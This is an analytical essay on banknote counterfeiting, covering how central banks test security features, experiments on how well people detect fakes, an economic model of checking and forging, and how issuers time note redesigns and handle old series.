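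In its 2010 method, the Bank of Canada gave members of the public 300 samples, 60 of them counterfeit, and asked them to find the fakes. The Bank covered everything except the feature it was testing, and recorded how often people were right and how long they took. It first tried the method on existing notes so it could compare the results with real counterfeiting.

De Heij criticized the ECB, US and Canadian methods for not fully accounting for a counterfeiter's time and investment, and for including no physical or chemical measurements comparing genuine features with fakes. Only the Canadians asked the public. The most serious complaint is that all three methods focused on single features, although a counterfeiter has to produce a whole note. Grading each feature separately can't show that one technique defeats two of them, just as testing the two machines in the example separately would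 miss their shared weakness.

### Trying to copy the prototype

An issuer can look for weaknesses in its own designs by having specialists attack them. Reid calls this adversarial analysis in *Countering Counterfeiting*. The analyst acts as a counterfeiter and makes simulated fakes in a laboratory, using what forensic examination of real counterfeits has revealed about criminals' materials and methods.

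Many central banks have done this at the Reproduction Research Centre in Copenhagen, which eight of them set up in the 1980s as colour copiers spread. In 2016, according to Central Banking's *To play the counterfeiter*, the centre had three full-time technicians and 14 member banks, each of which spent two or three weeks a year there trying to imitate features with commercially available equipment. Victoria Cleland, then the Bank of England's chief cashier, said the Bank wanted to know how long a copy took to make, what it cost, what equipment it required and how convincing it was. These are mostly the questions that de Heij found missing from the scoring methods.

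The Bank of England tested the polymer and every feature of its new notes at the centre before approving the final design. Feature suppliers were usually not involved in the tests. They tend to think highly of their own products, and one had described its new foil as virtually impossible to counterfeit. The centre had traditionally concentrated on features for the public, but by 2016 it was also working on machine-readable ones. Members sign a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't tell how many features failed.

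In trial counterfeiting, a small team can show within a few weeks that a feature is easy to copy, but if the team fails, a criminal with more time may still succeed. Reid's analysts can learn only from counterfeits that the authorities have already found.

Since de Heij's study, central banks have continued to combine expert selection, attacks and user tests. The Reserve Bank of Australia assessed more than 200 features for function, durability, cost, readiness for production and resistance to counterfeiting. Those it chose include a moving image of a flying bird, a number that reverses and a rolling colour effect. By 2021 people had found fewer than 50 fakes of the new series, all of low quality and each missing at least one important visible feature. That is encouraging, but the last of the new notes had come out only in October 2020, and counterfeiters could still copy the old ones. The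 ECB now funds research on perception and cognition as well as on security features.

The Federal Reserve has its own laboratory for attacking possible new features at various levels of sophistication. For 2025 it budgeted $6.3 million for counterfeit threat analysis, including three new analysts, because the agencies and foreign central banks that used to help had less time for banknotes. Some of the money was for studying whether artificial intelligence could help examine suspected fakes, and some was for developing a standard way to identify and rank counterfeiting risks, which the US currency agencies were still working on 16 years after SecureCalc.

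## Whether people check their money

Public verifiability is the ability of ordinary people to tell a genuine note from a fake without equipment. It requires a feature they can check, knowledge of how to check it properly, and a reason to look. An issuer can design the feature and teach people how to use it, but has much less influence over whether they look.

Genuine notes usually have good enough security features, but people still accept crude fakes. Judson puts nearly 90 percent of the passed US counterfeits of $20 or less in a lower-quality group. In fiscal year 2023, fakes in these denominations cost the US public about $14 million, and the better ones accounted for less than $2 million of that. Most fake euros also have no security features or only very poor imitations, according to the ECB.

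### Knowledge and reasons to look

De Nederlandsche Bank has surveyed the Dutch public about banknotes since the early 1980s. Its *Confidence in cash remains high even with decreasing use* reports that 90 percent of people could name at least one security feature unprompted, most often the watermark (69 percent) or the hologram (39 percent). Yet 59 percent said they had never checked a note.

Most people know few details of their banknotes. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2021) cites survey results in which only 6 percent of people knew what picture the watermark shows. Someone who knows only that there should be a watermark may accept a grey smudge in the right place. In De Nederlandsche Bank's *Kennis en waardering van eurobankbiljetten in Nederland 2025* (2025), most people could name only the most striking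 parts of the €50 note, such as the number, the colours and the hologram. A colour printer can easily reproduce the number and the colours. People also need to know where to look. *Strategic Eye Movements are Used to Support Object Authentication* explains that the telling detail in most security features is so small that a person has to look straight at it.

People who trust their money have little reason to inspect it. Dutch confidence in the authenticity of euro notes was 7.7 out of 10 in the survey with the 59 percent figure, and had risen to 8.0 in De Nederlandsche Bank's *The Dutch support cash regardless of whether they use it* (2025). The Dutch seldom check notes from a cash machine or change from a shop, according to De Nederlandsche Bank's *The Dutch rarely check a banknote for authenticity*. They look more closely if they have had a fake before, are buying directly from another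 person, or notice that the note feels strange. In 2024, when Canada's counterfeiting rate was 9 ppm, more than 95 percent of respondents to a Bank of Canada survey were also confident that the notes in circulation were authentic.

This trust is reasonable. A retailer receives about 120 notes a day and a private person one or two, by de Heij's figures for the Netherlands. Suppose that one note in 80,000 is fake, which is Judson's most likely estimate for the United States. A retailer would then meet a fake about every 670 days:

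80,000 ÷ 120 ≈ 670

A private person who received three notes every two days would wait about 146 years to receive a counterfeit. The real difference between private people and shops is probably larger, because counterfeiters prefer to spend their notes in shops.

At the same rate, someone who accepts a $20 note without looking loses at most a fortieth of a cent on average. If that person's time is worth $18 an hour, one second of looking costs half a cent, or twenty times as much. So for most people most of the time, a deliberate check isn't worth the trouble. De Heij thinks a check should take a retailer less than two seconds and a member of the public no more than six, but by this estimate even two seconds is too long unless the note or the buyer seems suspicious.

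Checking can also be awkward, because it may look like an accusation. The Bank of Canada's *Bank notes* page tells customers to "expect the check" and not to take offence, since a careful clerk protects everyone. In the Bank's *Polymer series* (2013), a survey about its plastic notes, 92 to 94 percent of respondents said that checking notes at the till was acceptable, though people may be less patient in a queue than their answers suggest.

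According to Judson, retailers that knowingly accept fakes rather than confront a customer fear not only embarrassment but also that an argument could turn violent, put bystanders at risk or drive away customers. Any of these would cost them far more than the note. Judson doesn't estimate how many shops do this. A large retailer would have reason to, since passed counterfeits cost about 30 cents per US resident in fiscal year 2023 and are small beside a company's other losses.

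As a result, fakes move on to the bank. According to Corbin, a counterfeit specialist writing in the trade-press column *Counterfeit Corner*, there is only a small chance that a cash handler will recognise a counterfeit and call the police, and commercial banks detect most of the rest. A fake that turns up at the bank may have fooled the cash handler, or the cash handler may have spotted it and said nothing. The two cases look the same in the statistics, but better training would help only in the first.

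### What people catch when they try

Experiments can show how well people spot fakes when they do look. In the largest experiment covered here, van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues (2016, *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?*) tested 250 consumers and 261 retail cashiers in the Netherlands and Germany. Each person sorted 200 euro notes, 20 of which were fake. Central banks often argue that clean notes make fakes easier to spot, so some people got a fairly clean set and others a more soiled one.

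Consumers caught 79 percent of the fakes but also rejected 8.3 percent of the genuine notes. Cashiers caught 88 percent and rejected 4.8 percent. In the clean sets, cashiers caught 4.4 percentage points more fakes, while consumers did no better. People given clean sets also rejected more genuine notes, by about 1.5 points. Clean notes had made people more suspicious but no better at telling genuine notes from fakes. The false alarm rate was highest for notes that looked brand new, at 14.7 percent.

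People improved considerably during the test, and the advantage of clean notes disappeared as they gained experience. Those who reported checking more features caught more fakes, and elderly people did significantly worse. Van der Horst and colleagues recommend teaching people with real counterfeits where possible, which fits the improvement during the test. They also cite two earlier tests, in which Dutch consumers caught 83 percent of fakes and Canadian consumers 69 percent.

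Nobody should expect rates like these in a shop. The participants knew that they were looking for fakes, and one note in ten was fake. If the consumers had been just as suspicious in a country where one note in 80,000 is fake, they would have rejected about 6,600 genuine notes for every fake they came across:

80,000 × 0.083 ≈ 6,600

Cash would be unusable. People in real life must be much less suspicious than this, so they must also miss more fakes.

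To compare people who differ in suspicion, psychologists use a score called d′ ("d-prime"), which combines the share of fakes a person catches (the hit rate) with the share of genuine notes the person wrongly rejects (the false-alarm rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Someone who rejects notes at random has a d′ of 0, and a d′ of 1.25 counts as reasonably good. The average rates in the 2016 experiment correspond to a d′ of about 2.2 for consumers and 2.8 for cashiers.

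van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2020), in *Finding counterfeited banknotes*, used this score to compare sight with touch. They had 20 fakes, each of which had fooled somebody in real life, and 40 genuine notes. In one experiment 63 members of the public and 14 central-bank experts saw pictures of the notes on a screen for half a second, one second or up to ten seconds. In another, 30 members of the public and 10 experts handled the notes themselves. Some wore a blindfold, and each person had about a second per note in one round and up to ten seconds in the other.

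The table gives the public's scores. The last column converts each score into the share of fakes a person would catch if they wrongly rejected one genuine note in ten.

| What people could use | d′ | Fakes caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Touch, about 1 second | 0.58 | 24% |
| Sight, half a second | 0.86 | 33% |
| Sight, 1 second | 1.05 | 41% |
| Sight and touch, about 1 second | 1.8 | 70% |
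| Sight and touch, up to 10 seconds | 2.4 | 87% |

Most people who saw a picture of a banknote for half a second thought they were guessing, but they did clearly better than chance. Looking at the screen for longer made no reliable difference, but having more time to handle a note helped. Experts did much better than the public throughout.

The measured jump from sight alone to sight and touch is probably too large, because the people using only sight had pictures, which can't show a colour shift or a moving image and barely showed the watermark, while the others had real notes. Each handling group also had only 15 members of the public. An earlier Canadian experiment that van der Horst and colleagues describe made a fairer comparison by putting real notes in plastic sleeves. Participants caught 87 percent of fakes by sight, 74 percent by touch and 92 percent with both.

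Touch alone was the weakest method in both countries, but cashiers use it most. The 29 cash handlers in the Bank of Canada's focus groups said they felt a note first and looked at its features only if something felt unusual. They didn't expect the new $20 note to change this. In an internal DNB study, two mystery shoppers paid in 30 shops with genuine notes that DNB had altered to look suspicious, and about half of the retailers checked them with their fingertips. Even an excellent moving image can't help a cashier catch a fake that feels genuine if the cashier looks only when a note feels unusual.

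### Expecting to see a fake

People are worse at finding things they rarely see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In laboratory searches, observers missed targets more than four times as often when they appeared in 1 percent of searches as when they appeared in half. Psychologists worry about this mainly in airport screening and medical scans, but it may also apply to banknotes, since far fewer than 1 percent are fake.

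In a 2021 study, van der Horst and colleagues tried to change how many fakes people expected. They showed 422 Dutch adults pictures of €20 and €50 notes for one second each. Half of the notes were fake, but before each block of pictures people read that the share would be a third, a half or two thirds. Each fake was a genuine note with one counterfeit feature, either the hologram on the right or the colour-changing number on the left. On some notes, the researchers also put a pink frame around one of these features to see whether it would draw people's eyes to the right place.

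People caught more fakes when the frame surrounded the counterfeit feature than when it surrounded the genuine one. The effect was statistically reliable but small. A frame can also mislead people by drawing their attention away from other features. An issuer doesn't know which feature the next counterfeiter will copy badly, so it would have to frame them all, and the experiment didn't test that.

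When people expected more fakes, they caught more of them, but they also tended to reject more genuine notes, and their d′ did not reliably improve. The task was very hard, with a d′ of 0.39 on notes without a frame, so van der Horst and colleagues repeated it with 66 psychology students who could look for as long as they liked. The students scored 1.73. The frame and the expectation of more fakes helped them as well, and this time the expectation also made them better at telling fake notes from genuine ones. It seems that suspicion improves accuracy only if people have time to act on it. They usually don't at a till, where most Dutch cashiers decide within three seconds.

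Van der Horst and colleagues mention an unusual remedy, in which a central bank would deliberately circulate fakes and reward anyone who spotted and reported one. This would give people practice and a reason to look. It would also undermine trust in the bank's own notes. Van der Horst and colleagues leave aside the legal problems.

### A model of checking and forging

The experimenters decided how many fakes people met and how good those fakes were. In real life counterfeiters decide this, and they respond to how carefully people check. If nobody looks, bad fakes pass easily and more people start making them, but once fakes become common, people begin to look. Quercioli and Smith modeled this mathematically and tested the model mainly against Secret Service data.

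The model covers notes of one face value at a time and uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | Face value of the note |
| q | Quality of the fakes |
| v | Verification rate, the chance that a person handed a fake notices it |
| χ(v) | Effort needed to reach the verification rate v against a fake of quality 1 |
| χ′(v) | Slope of χ(v), or how fast the effort grows as v rises |
| δ(v) | Discovery rate, the chance that someone catches a fake when its holder tries to pass it on |
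| κ | Counterfeiting rate, the share of notes changing hands that are fake |

*Counterfeiters choose quality.* Better fakes cost more to make but pass more often. A counterfeiter makes x notes, of which a fraction f(v) gets past the first person and the police. Subtracting the production cost c(q) and the expected legal cost ℓ gives the profit:

profit = f(v)xΔ − c(q) − ℓ

*Free entry removes the profit.* Anyone can become a counterfeiter. If forging paid well, more people would take it up, the public would grow more careful, and fewer fakes would pass, until the profit fell to zero. This zero-profit condition and the counterfeiter's best choice of quality together determine v and q. The counterfeiting rate κ does not enter this step, because counterfeiters spend notes but never accept them.

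*Receivers choose effort.* To reach the verification rate v against fakes of quality q, a person needs effort qχ(v), so fakes that are twice as good take twice as much effort. A person loses money only if the note is fake, the person misses it, and somebody catches it when the person tries to spend it. The total cost per note is therefore

qχ(v) + κ(1 − v)δ(v)Δ

Each person takes δ(v), which depends on everybody else, as given. Raising one's own v slightly costs qχ′(v) in effort per unit and saves κδ(v)Δ in expected losses. A sensible person stops when the two are equal, and rearranging that equation gives the counterfeiting rate:

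κ = qχ′(v) ÷ (δ(v)Δ)

The ratio is the extra cost of checking a little more carefully, divided by what a person stands to lose on a fake. That loss is the note's face value multiplied by the chance that somebody else catches it.

How carefully each person checks their money depends on how carefully everyone else does, because other people's checking affects the discovery rate. Quercioli and Smith call this contest among honest users of money the hot potato game. If no shop or bank ever caught a fake, its holder could spend it like real money and would have no reason to check.

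Counterfeiters' costs determine how often people must catch fakes for counterfeiting to just break even. The number of fakes then rises or falls until it is just high enough to make people check that carefully.

### A worked example

Quercioli and Smith illustrate the model with simple formulas. The cost of quality is c(q) = q⁵, the effort function is χ(v) = v³, each counterfeiter makes x = 2 notes, and the legal cost is ℓ = 10. There are no police to seize notes, so the fraction that passes is 1 − v. The zero-profit condition becomes

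2Δ(1 − v) − q⁵ − 10 = 0

and the best choice of quality satisfies

q⁵ = 2Δv ÷ 15

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

v = (15/16)(1 − 5/Δ)

Nobody forges notes of $5 or less, because two of them bring in at most $10, which only covers the legal cost. For larger notes the verification rate rises towards 15/16, or about 94 percent. (The caption to their graph gives a ceiling of 0.8, but that doesn't follow from these values.)

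To get κ, the model also needs the discovery rate. In the example a holder takes the note to a bank a quarter of the time, and the bank catches 80 percent of fakes, so δ(v) = 0.2 + 0.75v. For a $20 note, v is 0.70 and q is 1.13, which makes the numerator qχ′(v) about 1.68 and the denominator about 14.5:

κ ≈ 1.68 ÷ 14.5 ≈ 0.116

| Note | Verification rate v | Quality q | Counterfeiting rate κ |
|---|---|---|---|
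| $10 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 10.9% |
| $20 | 0.70 | 1.13 | 11.6% |
| $50 | 0.84 | 1.41 | 7.2% |
| $100 | 0.89 | 1.64 | 4.5% |

Higher-value notes attract better fakes, but people check them so much more carefully that a smaller share of the fakes pass. The counterfeiting rate is highest at a note value of about $15 and falls above and below that.

The example is useful for showing the direction of the effects, but the sizes of its numbers mean nothing. Quercioli and Smith put the real rate at about one in 10,000, not one in nine. They also estimated from their data that the extra cost of checking a little more carefully peaked at about a quarter of a cent, for the $100 note.

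Suppose that a new feature halves the effort of checking at every verification rate, so that χ(v) = v³/2. Effort enters the counterfeiter's choice of quality only through the ratio χ(v)/χ′(v). Halving both parts leaves the ratio alone, so v and q stay exactly the same. But χ′(v) is half as large, and therefore κ is too. For the $20 note:

| Change | v | q | Effort per note | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
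| None | 0.70 | 1.13 | 0.39 | 11.6% |
| Checking costs half as much | 0.70 | 1.13 | 0.20 | 5.8% |
| Quality costs half as much to produce | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.45 | 13.3% |
| Legal cost doubles | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.11 | 6.2% |

If an issuer made checking easier and then tested the public on the fakes in circulation, people would catch no larger a share than before. But there would be half as many fakes, and people would spend half as much effort checking for them. A survey of detection rates can therefore miss the main effect of a good security feature.

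### What the model predicts

Easier checking reduces both counterfeiting and the effort people put into checking. It also raises the verification rate and lowers the quality of fakes in Quercioli and Smith's general result, but the example shows this needn't happen when the effort falls in the same proportion everywhere.

When forging gets cheaper, fakes become better and more common, and people have to work harder to spot them. The verification rate may also fall, depending on which costs have dropped. Quercioli and Smith use this to explain what happened when home printers arrived.

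Heavier penalties reduce counterfeiting, but they also make people check their money less carefully. In the example, doubling the penalty cuts the counterfeiting rate by nearly half, and people respond by cutting their effort by almost three quarters, so they catch 47 percent of fakes instead of 70 percent. Counterfeiters who face a larger penalty need more of their notes to pass to break even. If people stayed as careful as before, nobody would counterfeit, and there would then be no reason to be careful. The public is still better off, with fewer fakes and less effort spent checking. Quercioli and Smith's data don't test the effect of penalties, so this prediction is based only on theory.

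Other predictions have some support. In Judson and Porter's figures, which Quercioli and Smith cite, high-quality fakes made up 73.6 percent of passed $100 counterfeits but only 19.2 percent of $50s and less than 3 percent of other denominations. The passed rate for €500 notes was less than a tenth of the rate for €200 notes, as expected if people check the largest notes very carefully. Canada's coloured notes of the 1970s, which anyone could recognise at a glance, nearly stopped counterfeiting for a while.

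The Federal Reserve's sorting machines catch fakes that shops and banks have missed. The Federal Reserve's share of all the fakes found was largest for $1 notes and fell steadily up to the $50, even though small notes attract the crudest fakes, which should be the easiest to catch earlier. Quercioli and Smith argue that people hardly look at small notes, so even a terrible fake can change hands many times. The share rises again at $100, perhaps because commercial banks miss more of the very good fakes. A model in which people noticed the same share of fakes at every denomination couldn't explain the decline.

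### Weak points

In the model, nobody mistakes a genuine note for a fake, but some people in the experiments did. False alarms are probably one of the main burdens of checking, since they lead to arguments, delays and lost sales. An issuer could reduce the burden of checking considerably by making genuine notes easier to recognise, even if fakes were no easier to spot.

It also assumes that all receivers are the same, but a retailer sees a hundred times as many notes as a private person, cashiers catch more fakes than consumers, and some shops accept fakes knowingly. Counterfeiters can take advantage of these differences. Suppose half of all shops catch 90 percent of fakes and the other half catch 50 percent. The average is 70 percent, as for the $20 note in the example, but a counterfeiter who knows which shops are lax faces only a 50 percent risk. A shop that never confronts anyone poses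 no risk to the counterfeiter until the note reaches the bank. Extra training is therefore likely to do more good in careless shops than in careful ones, even if it raises the average detection rate by the same amount.

The model's assumption of rational effort is more defensible than it looks. People check more after they have been cheated or when a seller is a stranger, and hardly at all when fakes are very rare, which is roughly what the model requires. They do this even though few could say how common fakes are, and their beliefs don't always fit together. In the Bank of Canada's *Bank Note Confidence Survey*, about three quarters of the 2,700 respondents saw little chance of receiving a fake or having their own cash refused, but slightly more than half thought counterfeiting was a problem in Canada. The model leaves out the prevalence effect, though. When fakes become rarer, people try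 less hard and also notice less with the same effort, so a public that has seen few fakes for years may catch fewer of them than the model implies.

*Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange* (Fung and Shao, 2011) reaches the opposite conclusion about easier checking. In its model, a higher cost of verification tends to reduce counterfeiting. Sellers choose whether to enter the market, and when that cost is high, they enter only if enough buyers have genuine money. Fung and Shao admit that this result seems counterintuitive. Fakes in their model disappear at the end of each period, so nobody passes one on by accident.

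Quercioli and Smith's version seems more accurate for everyday payments. A supermarket doesn't close because banknotes have become harder to check, and people do pass on fakes without knowing it. Fung and Shao's reasoning might apply better to a market trader who could refuse large notes or stop taking cash. The benefit of easier checking therefore depends on how sellers behave.

Quercioli and Smith model a steady state, in which new fakes exactly replace the ones that police seize and people find. A redesign upsets this balance because people have to learn the new features while old notes remain in use. The model compares the position before a change with the position after everyone has adjusted, but it doesn't estimate how long the adjustment takes or how many fakes people accept in the meantime.

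## How often to redesign, and what to do about old notes

An issuer has to decide when to start work on a new banknote, usually before it knows how long the current one will resist counterfeiting. It also has to decide how long people may keep spending the old notes after the new ones appear. A mistake in either decision can leave the public with notes that counterfeiters already know how to copy.

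### Calendar, trigger and reserve

Under a calendar rule, an issuer redesigns its notes at fixed intervals, whether or not counterfeiting has gone up. The Bank of Canada did this for decades, bringing out a new series about every 15 years because counterfeiters got better at copying a design as they became familiar with it, according to Moxley and colleagues. A calendar lets printers, paper mills and machine makers plan ahead, but it wastes money when the old design still works, and the new design comes too late when counterfeiters learn quickly.

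Under a trigger rule, the issuer starts a redesign when counterfeiting passes a threshold. This avoids unnecessary redesigns, but counterfeiting can keep growing until the new notes are ready. Suppose that the threshold is 50 ppm, that counterfeiting then grows by 30 percent a year, and that a new note takes seven years:

50 × 1.3⁷ ≈ 314 ppm

To keep the counterfeit rate below 100 ppm, the issuer would have to start redesigning when it reaches about 16 ppm. The euro's rate was 14 ppm in 2025, one of its best years, so a rise to 16 ppm would be hard to tell from normal variation.

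An issuer can shorten the wait by keeping a finished design in reserve. If it needed only two years to print the notes and prepare the machines, counterfeiting in the same example would reach about 85 ppm instead of 314. The Swiss National Bank prepared a complete reserve series in 1984, never had to issue it, and began issuing a newer one in 1995. A reserve series costs a lot to develop, and it becomes outdated as copying equipment improves.

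Most issuers mix these rules. In 1993 the National Research Council, quoted by CashEssentials, told the US Treasury to assume that every security feature has a finite lifetime. The Council described a proactive strategy of adding features before counterfeiting rose sharply, which still had a threshold, but a much lower one than the reactive alternative. The ECB plans years ahead and adjusts its timing to the counterfeiting situation. The United States has a published calendar, but in 2018 it moved the $50 note ahead of the $5 after a security threat assessment, according to Coin World's *OIG report on BEP includes update on redesign schedule* (2021). After a surge in counterfeiting in the early 2000s, the Bank of Canada wanted a contingency plan for sudden increases. It planned to constantly research what was on the market, which is cheaper than keeping a finished series in reserve but slower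 to use.

### Seven to ten years in theory

People in the banknote industry often say that a new series should come out every seven to ten years. Currency News' *New Banknote Series* found no source for this convention, so it checked whether countries followed it. Of 167 countries, 96 had introduced at least one complete new series between 1995 and 2024. A country following the convention would have introduced three or four. A quarter of the countries had not redesigned or upgraded any notes. The count may miss series from the 1990s that have since disappeared, because it comes from a database of notes now in circulation.

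CashEssentials studied 161 issuers and found a median of 13 years between security upgrades. Some issuers waited less than 10 years and others close to 20. The median is probably a little high, because the study looked at each issuer's two most recent upgrades and kept the longer lifespan. Redesigns have become less common. Issuers introduced 163 new series and upgrades mainly for security in 1995–2004, and 102 in 2015–2024.

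Currency News argues that the convention made sense when digital copying was new and some major economies had more than 400 counterfeits per million notes. Rates of 100 or more per million are now rare. A longer interval saves money and materials and gives people more time to learn what a genuine note looks like.

The United States has moved a long way from the convention. In the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *$10 Note Gets a New Look* (2005), Treasury Secretary John Snow said the government expected to update the currency every seven to ten years. The table compares the intervals before and after that statement, using Coin World's dates for past redesigns and the Bureau's current schedule for the next ones.

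| Note | First modern redesign | Second | Years between | Next planned | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2000 | 2008 | 8 | 2032 | 24 |
| $10 | 2000 | 2006 | 6 | 2026 | 20 |
| $20 | 1998 | 2003 | 5 | 2030 | 27 |
| $50 | 1997 | 2004 | 7 | 2028 | 24 |
| $100 | 1996 | 2013 | 17 | 2034 | 21 |

The average interval rises from 8.6 years to 23.2. The $20 note, which casual counterfeiters used to copy most often, has the longest interval. Some intervals could grow further, because the Inspector General's report that Coin World summarises gave date ranges running to 2035 for the $5 and 2038 for the $100.

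The year printed on an American note doesn't show how old its design is. In October 2026 the Bureau was selling uncut sheets of "Series 2025" $100 notes, according to CoinNews' *BEP Offers $100 Uncut Currency Sheets With Trump Signature* (2026). The new series year reflects new signatures, but the design is still the one from 2013.

### Where the next notes stand

The new $10 note will almost certainly miss its 2026 issue date. As of 2023, production was due to start in 2025, according to Coin World's *Fed changes order for printing of notes in 2024* (2023), and the Federal Reserve still referred to a 2026 issue date in its print order for 2025. In March 2026 the U.S. Treasury told a court that the note was on schedule for production that year, but gave no date for issuing it (*Defendant's Status Report*, 2026). The print order for 2027, which the Federal Reserve (2026) approved in July,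 is for 173 to 198 million $10 notes and doesn't mention a new design.

The Bureau of Engraving and Printing normally unveils a design six to eight months before issue, and it doesn't seem to have unveiled the $10 by early December 2026. If it did so that month, the note would reach the public in the summer of 2027. The Bureau may already have started printing, but it doesn't seem to have announced that either. Some of the confusion comes from the Bureau's schedule, which lists "planned issuance dates" that, according to Coin World, are estimates of when the notes will be ready for production.

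A political decision about the $20 note in July 2026 doesn't seem to have changed the order in which notes will be redesigned. Ward and Lawder (2026), in *Trump administration puts plan for Harriet Tubman $20 bill on ice*, report that the Treasury no longer plans to put Tubman on the note. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not elaborate. The Bureau's schedule puts the $20 third, after the $10 and the $50.

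The euro's next series is at the design stage. On July 23, 2026, the ECB presented a shortlist of designs on European culture and on rivers and birds, and asked the public for its views (APA-OTS, *EZB präsentiert Endauswahl der Designs für die neuen Banknoten*, 2026). The survey was still open in mid-September (Euronews, *ECB invites Europeans to vote on future banknotes as deadline nears*, 2026). The ECB had not said when it would issue the notes (The Irish Times, *Beethoven or birds?*, 2026). The current series came out between 2013 and 2019, so its oldest design is 13 years old.

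The Swiss National Bank issued its current series between 2016 and 2019. It started work on the next one in 2024 and doesn't expect to issue it before the early 2030s.

### What stretches lead time

Lead time is the time from deciding on a new design to issuing it, and testing takes up much of it. For the new $10, the Bureau had to check more than 400 requirements in a feasibility test, pass a quality inspection, and then run its equipment at full production capacity. According to the American Council of the Blind, which had sued the Treasury for notes that blind people could use, the Bureau would still need two years after all three tests to get the note ready for delivery. If a test goes badly, the issuer may have to change a feature, a material or a press and test again. New presses also need acceptance tests.

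Counterfeiters can also lengthen the redesign process. The Treasury told the court in 2016 that "significant developments in counterfeiting technology" had made a delay necessary, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *American Council of the Blind et al v. O'Neill et al* (2019). The Treasury also argued that adding a raised feature for blind people to the existing $10 note would divert resources from the new, more secure one. Progress in counterfeiting can therefore both shorten the life of the old note and delay its replacement.

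Even a finished design takes about a year to reach the public, because machines have to be updated to recognise it. Before the new $10 came out in early 2006, the Bureau gave equipment makers initial test notes in February 2005 and final ones in August. An issuer can spare machine owners repeated updates by releasing all denominations at once, but it needs a large stock of every note on the same day. The United States spaces its denominations two years apart, so the last new note arrives eight years after the first.

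Politics and budgets delayed a new series of notes in Canada. The Bank of Canada's note-issuing department had to wait until 1997 for approval because the government was cutting costs, counterfeiting was low, and debit cards made it seem possible that people would soon stop using cash. The Bank then consulted the public, which chose Canadian wildlife as the theme, and designers produced prototypes. The government preferred something more modern, so the Bank spent another year consulting.

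U.S. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew announced in 2016 that the government would reveal design concepts, including the Tubman $20, in 2020. The Inspector General later found that Lew had announced this outside the formal process and that the interagency redesign committee had never intended to release the designs in 2020. By June 2020, the $20 had not entered the Bureau's development process.

Production can also fail after the design is finished. The United States unveiled a new $100 note in April 2010 and planned to issue it in February 2011. But the paper creased on the presses, which left blank gaps on some notes, and the Federal Reserve postponed the launch. It issued the note in October 2013, as WAMC's *All About the Benjamins* (2013) reported. Counterfeiters therefore had three and a half years to study pictures of the design, instead of the usual six to eight months. Largely because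 of these problems, the Bureau introduced formal procedures for developing notes and new technology in 2012 and 2013.

The Bank of Canada had a different problem with Luminus, an experimental material made of a polymer sheet between two layers of paper. The Bank expected it to last longer than ordinary paper and to carry a coloured image inside, rather like a watermark. Between 1995 and 1998 it tested 100,000 Luminus $5 notes in circulation and found no major problems. By September 1999 it planned to use the material for the whole new series. Three months later the material's owner withdrew its offer to supply it, because of technical difficulties in production and doubts about the market. The circulation trial had not shown that a factory could supply Luminus reliably.

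The Bank didn't have an equally secure material ready. It issued the new $10 in January 2001 on cotton paper, with three shiny gold maple leaves as an improvised substitute for the image inside the Luminus. These notes proved too easy to counterfeit, so the Bank had to upgrade the $10 in 2005 and the $5 in 2006. For the $20, $50 and $100, it gave up waiting for Luminus and chose a proven paper that European central banks already used. It issued all three in 2004.

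### When the work has to start

If a design resists copying for T years and its successor takes L years to produce, work on the successor must start by year

T − L

counting from the day the current design comes out.

Canada's colour-changing foil patch shows what happens when an issuer starts late. The Bank of Canada first issued the patch in December 1989, and good copies of it appeared on fake $100 notes in 2001, so T was about 11 years. The Bank got approval for a new series in 1997 and issued the new $100 in 2004, which makes L seven years:

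11 − 7 = 4

The Bank should have started around the beginning of 1994, four years after the patch came out. It started about three years late, and the new $100 arrived about three years after counterfeiters had copied the old one.

The seven years were only enough because the Bank bought most of its new features from suppliers. It had spent 16 years developing the foil patch. If it had wanted to develop a replacement of its own in the same way, the sum would have been

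11 − 16 = −5

Work on the replacement would have had to start five years before the Bank issued the original patch. If every later feature also took 16 years to develop and lasted 11, the Bank would have to start a new project every 11 years, and two projects would overlap for five years out of every 11. On average, the number of successors in development at once is

L ÷ T = 16 ÷ 11 ≈ 1.5

The US committee has been working on its schedule since 2011, so the lead time for the new $10 is at least 15 years. If US designs lasted only seven years, the short end of Snow's range, the United States would always need two successors in development, and occasionally three. The euro area also had to start early. It began preparing its second series before it issued its first notes in 2002, according to CashEssentials, and the first of the new notes came out in 2013. Work on the American notes of 1996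 began in the 1980s, according to *The issuance of series-1996 $100 Federal Reserve notes*.

This arithmetic is hard to apply because nobody knows T until counterfeiters have succeeded. Suppose experts expect a design to last between 8 and 14 years, and L is seven years. An issuer that wants to be safe has to start work on the successor in year 1. If the current design then lasts 14 years, the successor is ready six years early and can serve as a reserve. An issuer that waits until year 7 saves money if the design lasts, but could face six years of good fakes if it fails in year 8. Starting early seems the better choice when counterfeiting can surge quickly, as long as the issuer can still update the finished design while it waits.

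### Counterfeiters can keep copying the old note

Counterfeiters copy the weakest note that shops still accept. After Canada's new high-value notes came out in 2004, nearly three quarters of the fakes in circulation still imitated older series. A wave of counterfeits in 2002 and 2003 imitated a series that had long been out of circulation. Moxley and colleagues conclude that issuers must remove old notes quickly and discourage people from accepting them.

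Destroying old notes only as they return for sorting is slow. If one in ten came back each year, roughly the rate for Canada's $100, the share left after ten years would be

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

More than a third of the old notes would still be out there, and the ones in safes and drawers would probably come back even more slowly.

An issuer should therefore also allow for W, the time shops take to stop accepting old notes, which makes the latest starting point T − L − W. If Canadian shops had needed three years to stop taking the old $100, the Bank would have had to start in year 1 instead of year 4.

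### A model of the new $100

The United States issued a much more secure $100 note in 1996 but kept honouring the old ones, which looked self-defeating. Green and Weber (1996), in *Will The New $100 Bill Decrease Counterfeiting?*, used a mathematical model to test whether the policy could work anyway.

In the model, traders meet in random pairs. Each makes a good they don't want to consume, so they have to sell it for money and then buy what they do want. Traders recognise new notes but can't tell genuine old notes from fakes. Some of the people they meet are government agents, who can always tell the difference. An agent takes any old note and gives a new one in return only if the old one is genuine. A trader who loses a fake can either make another or drop out of trade for good.

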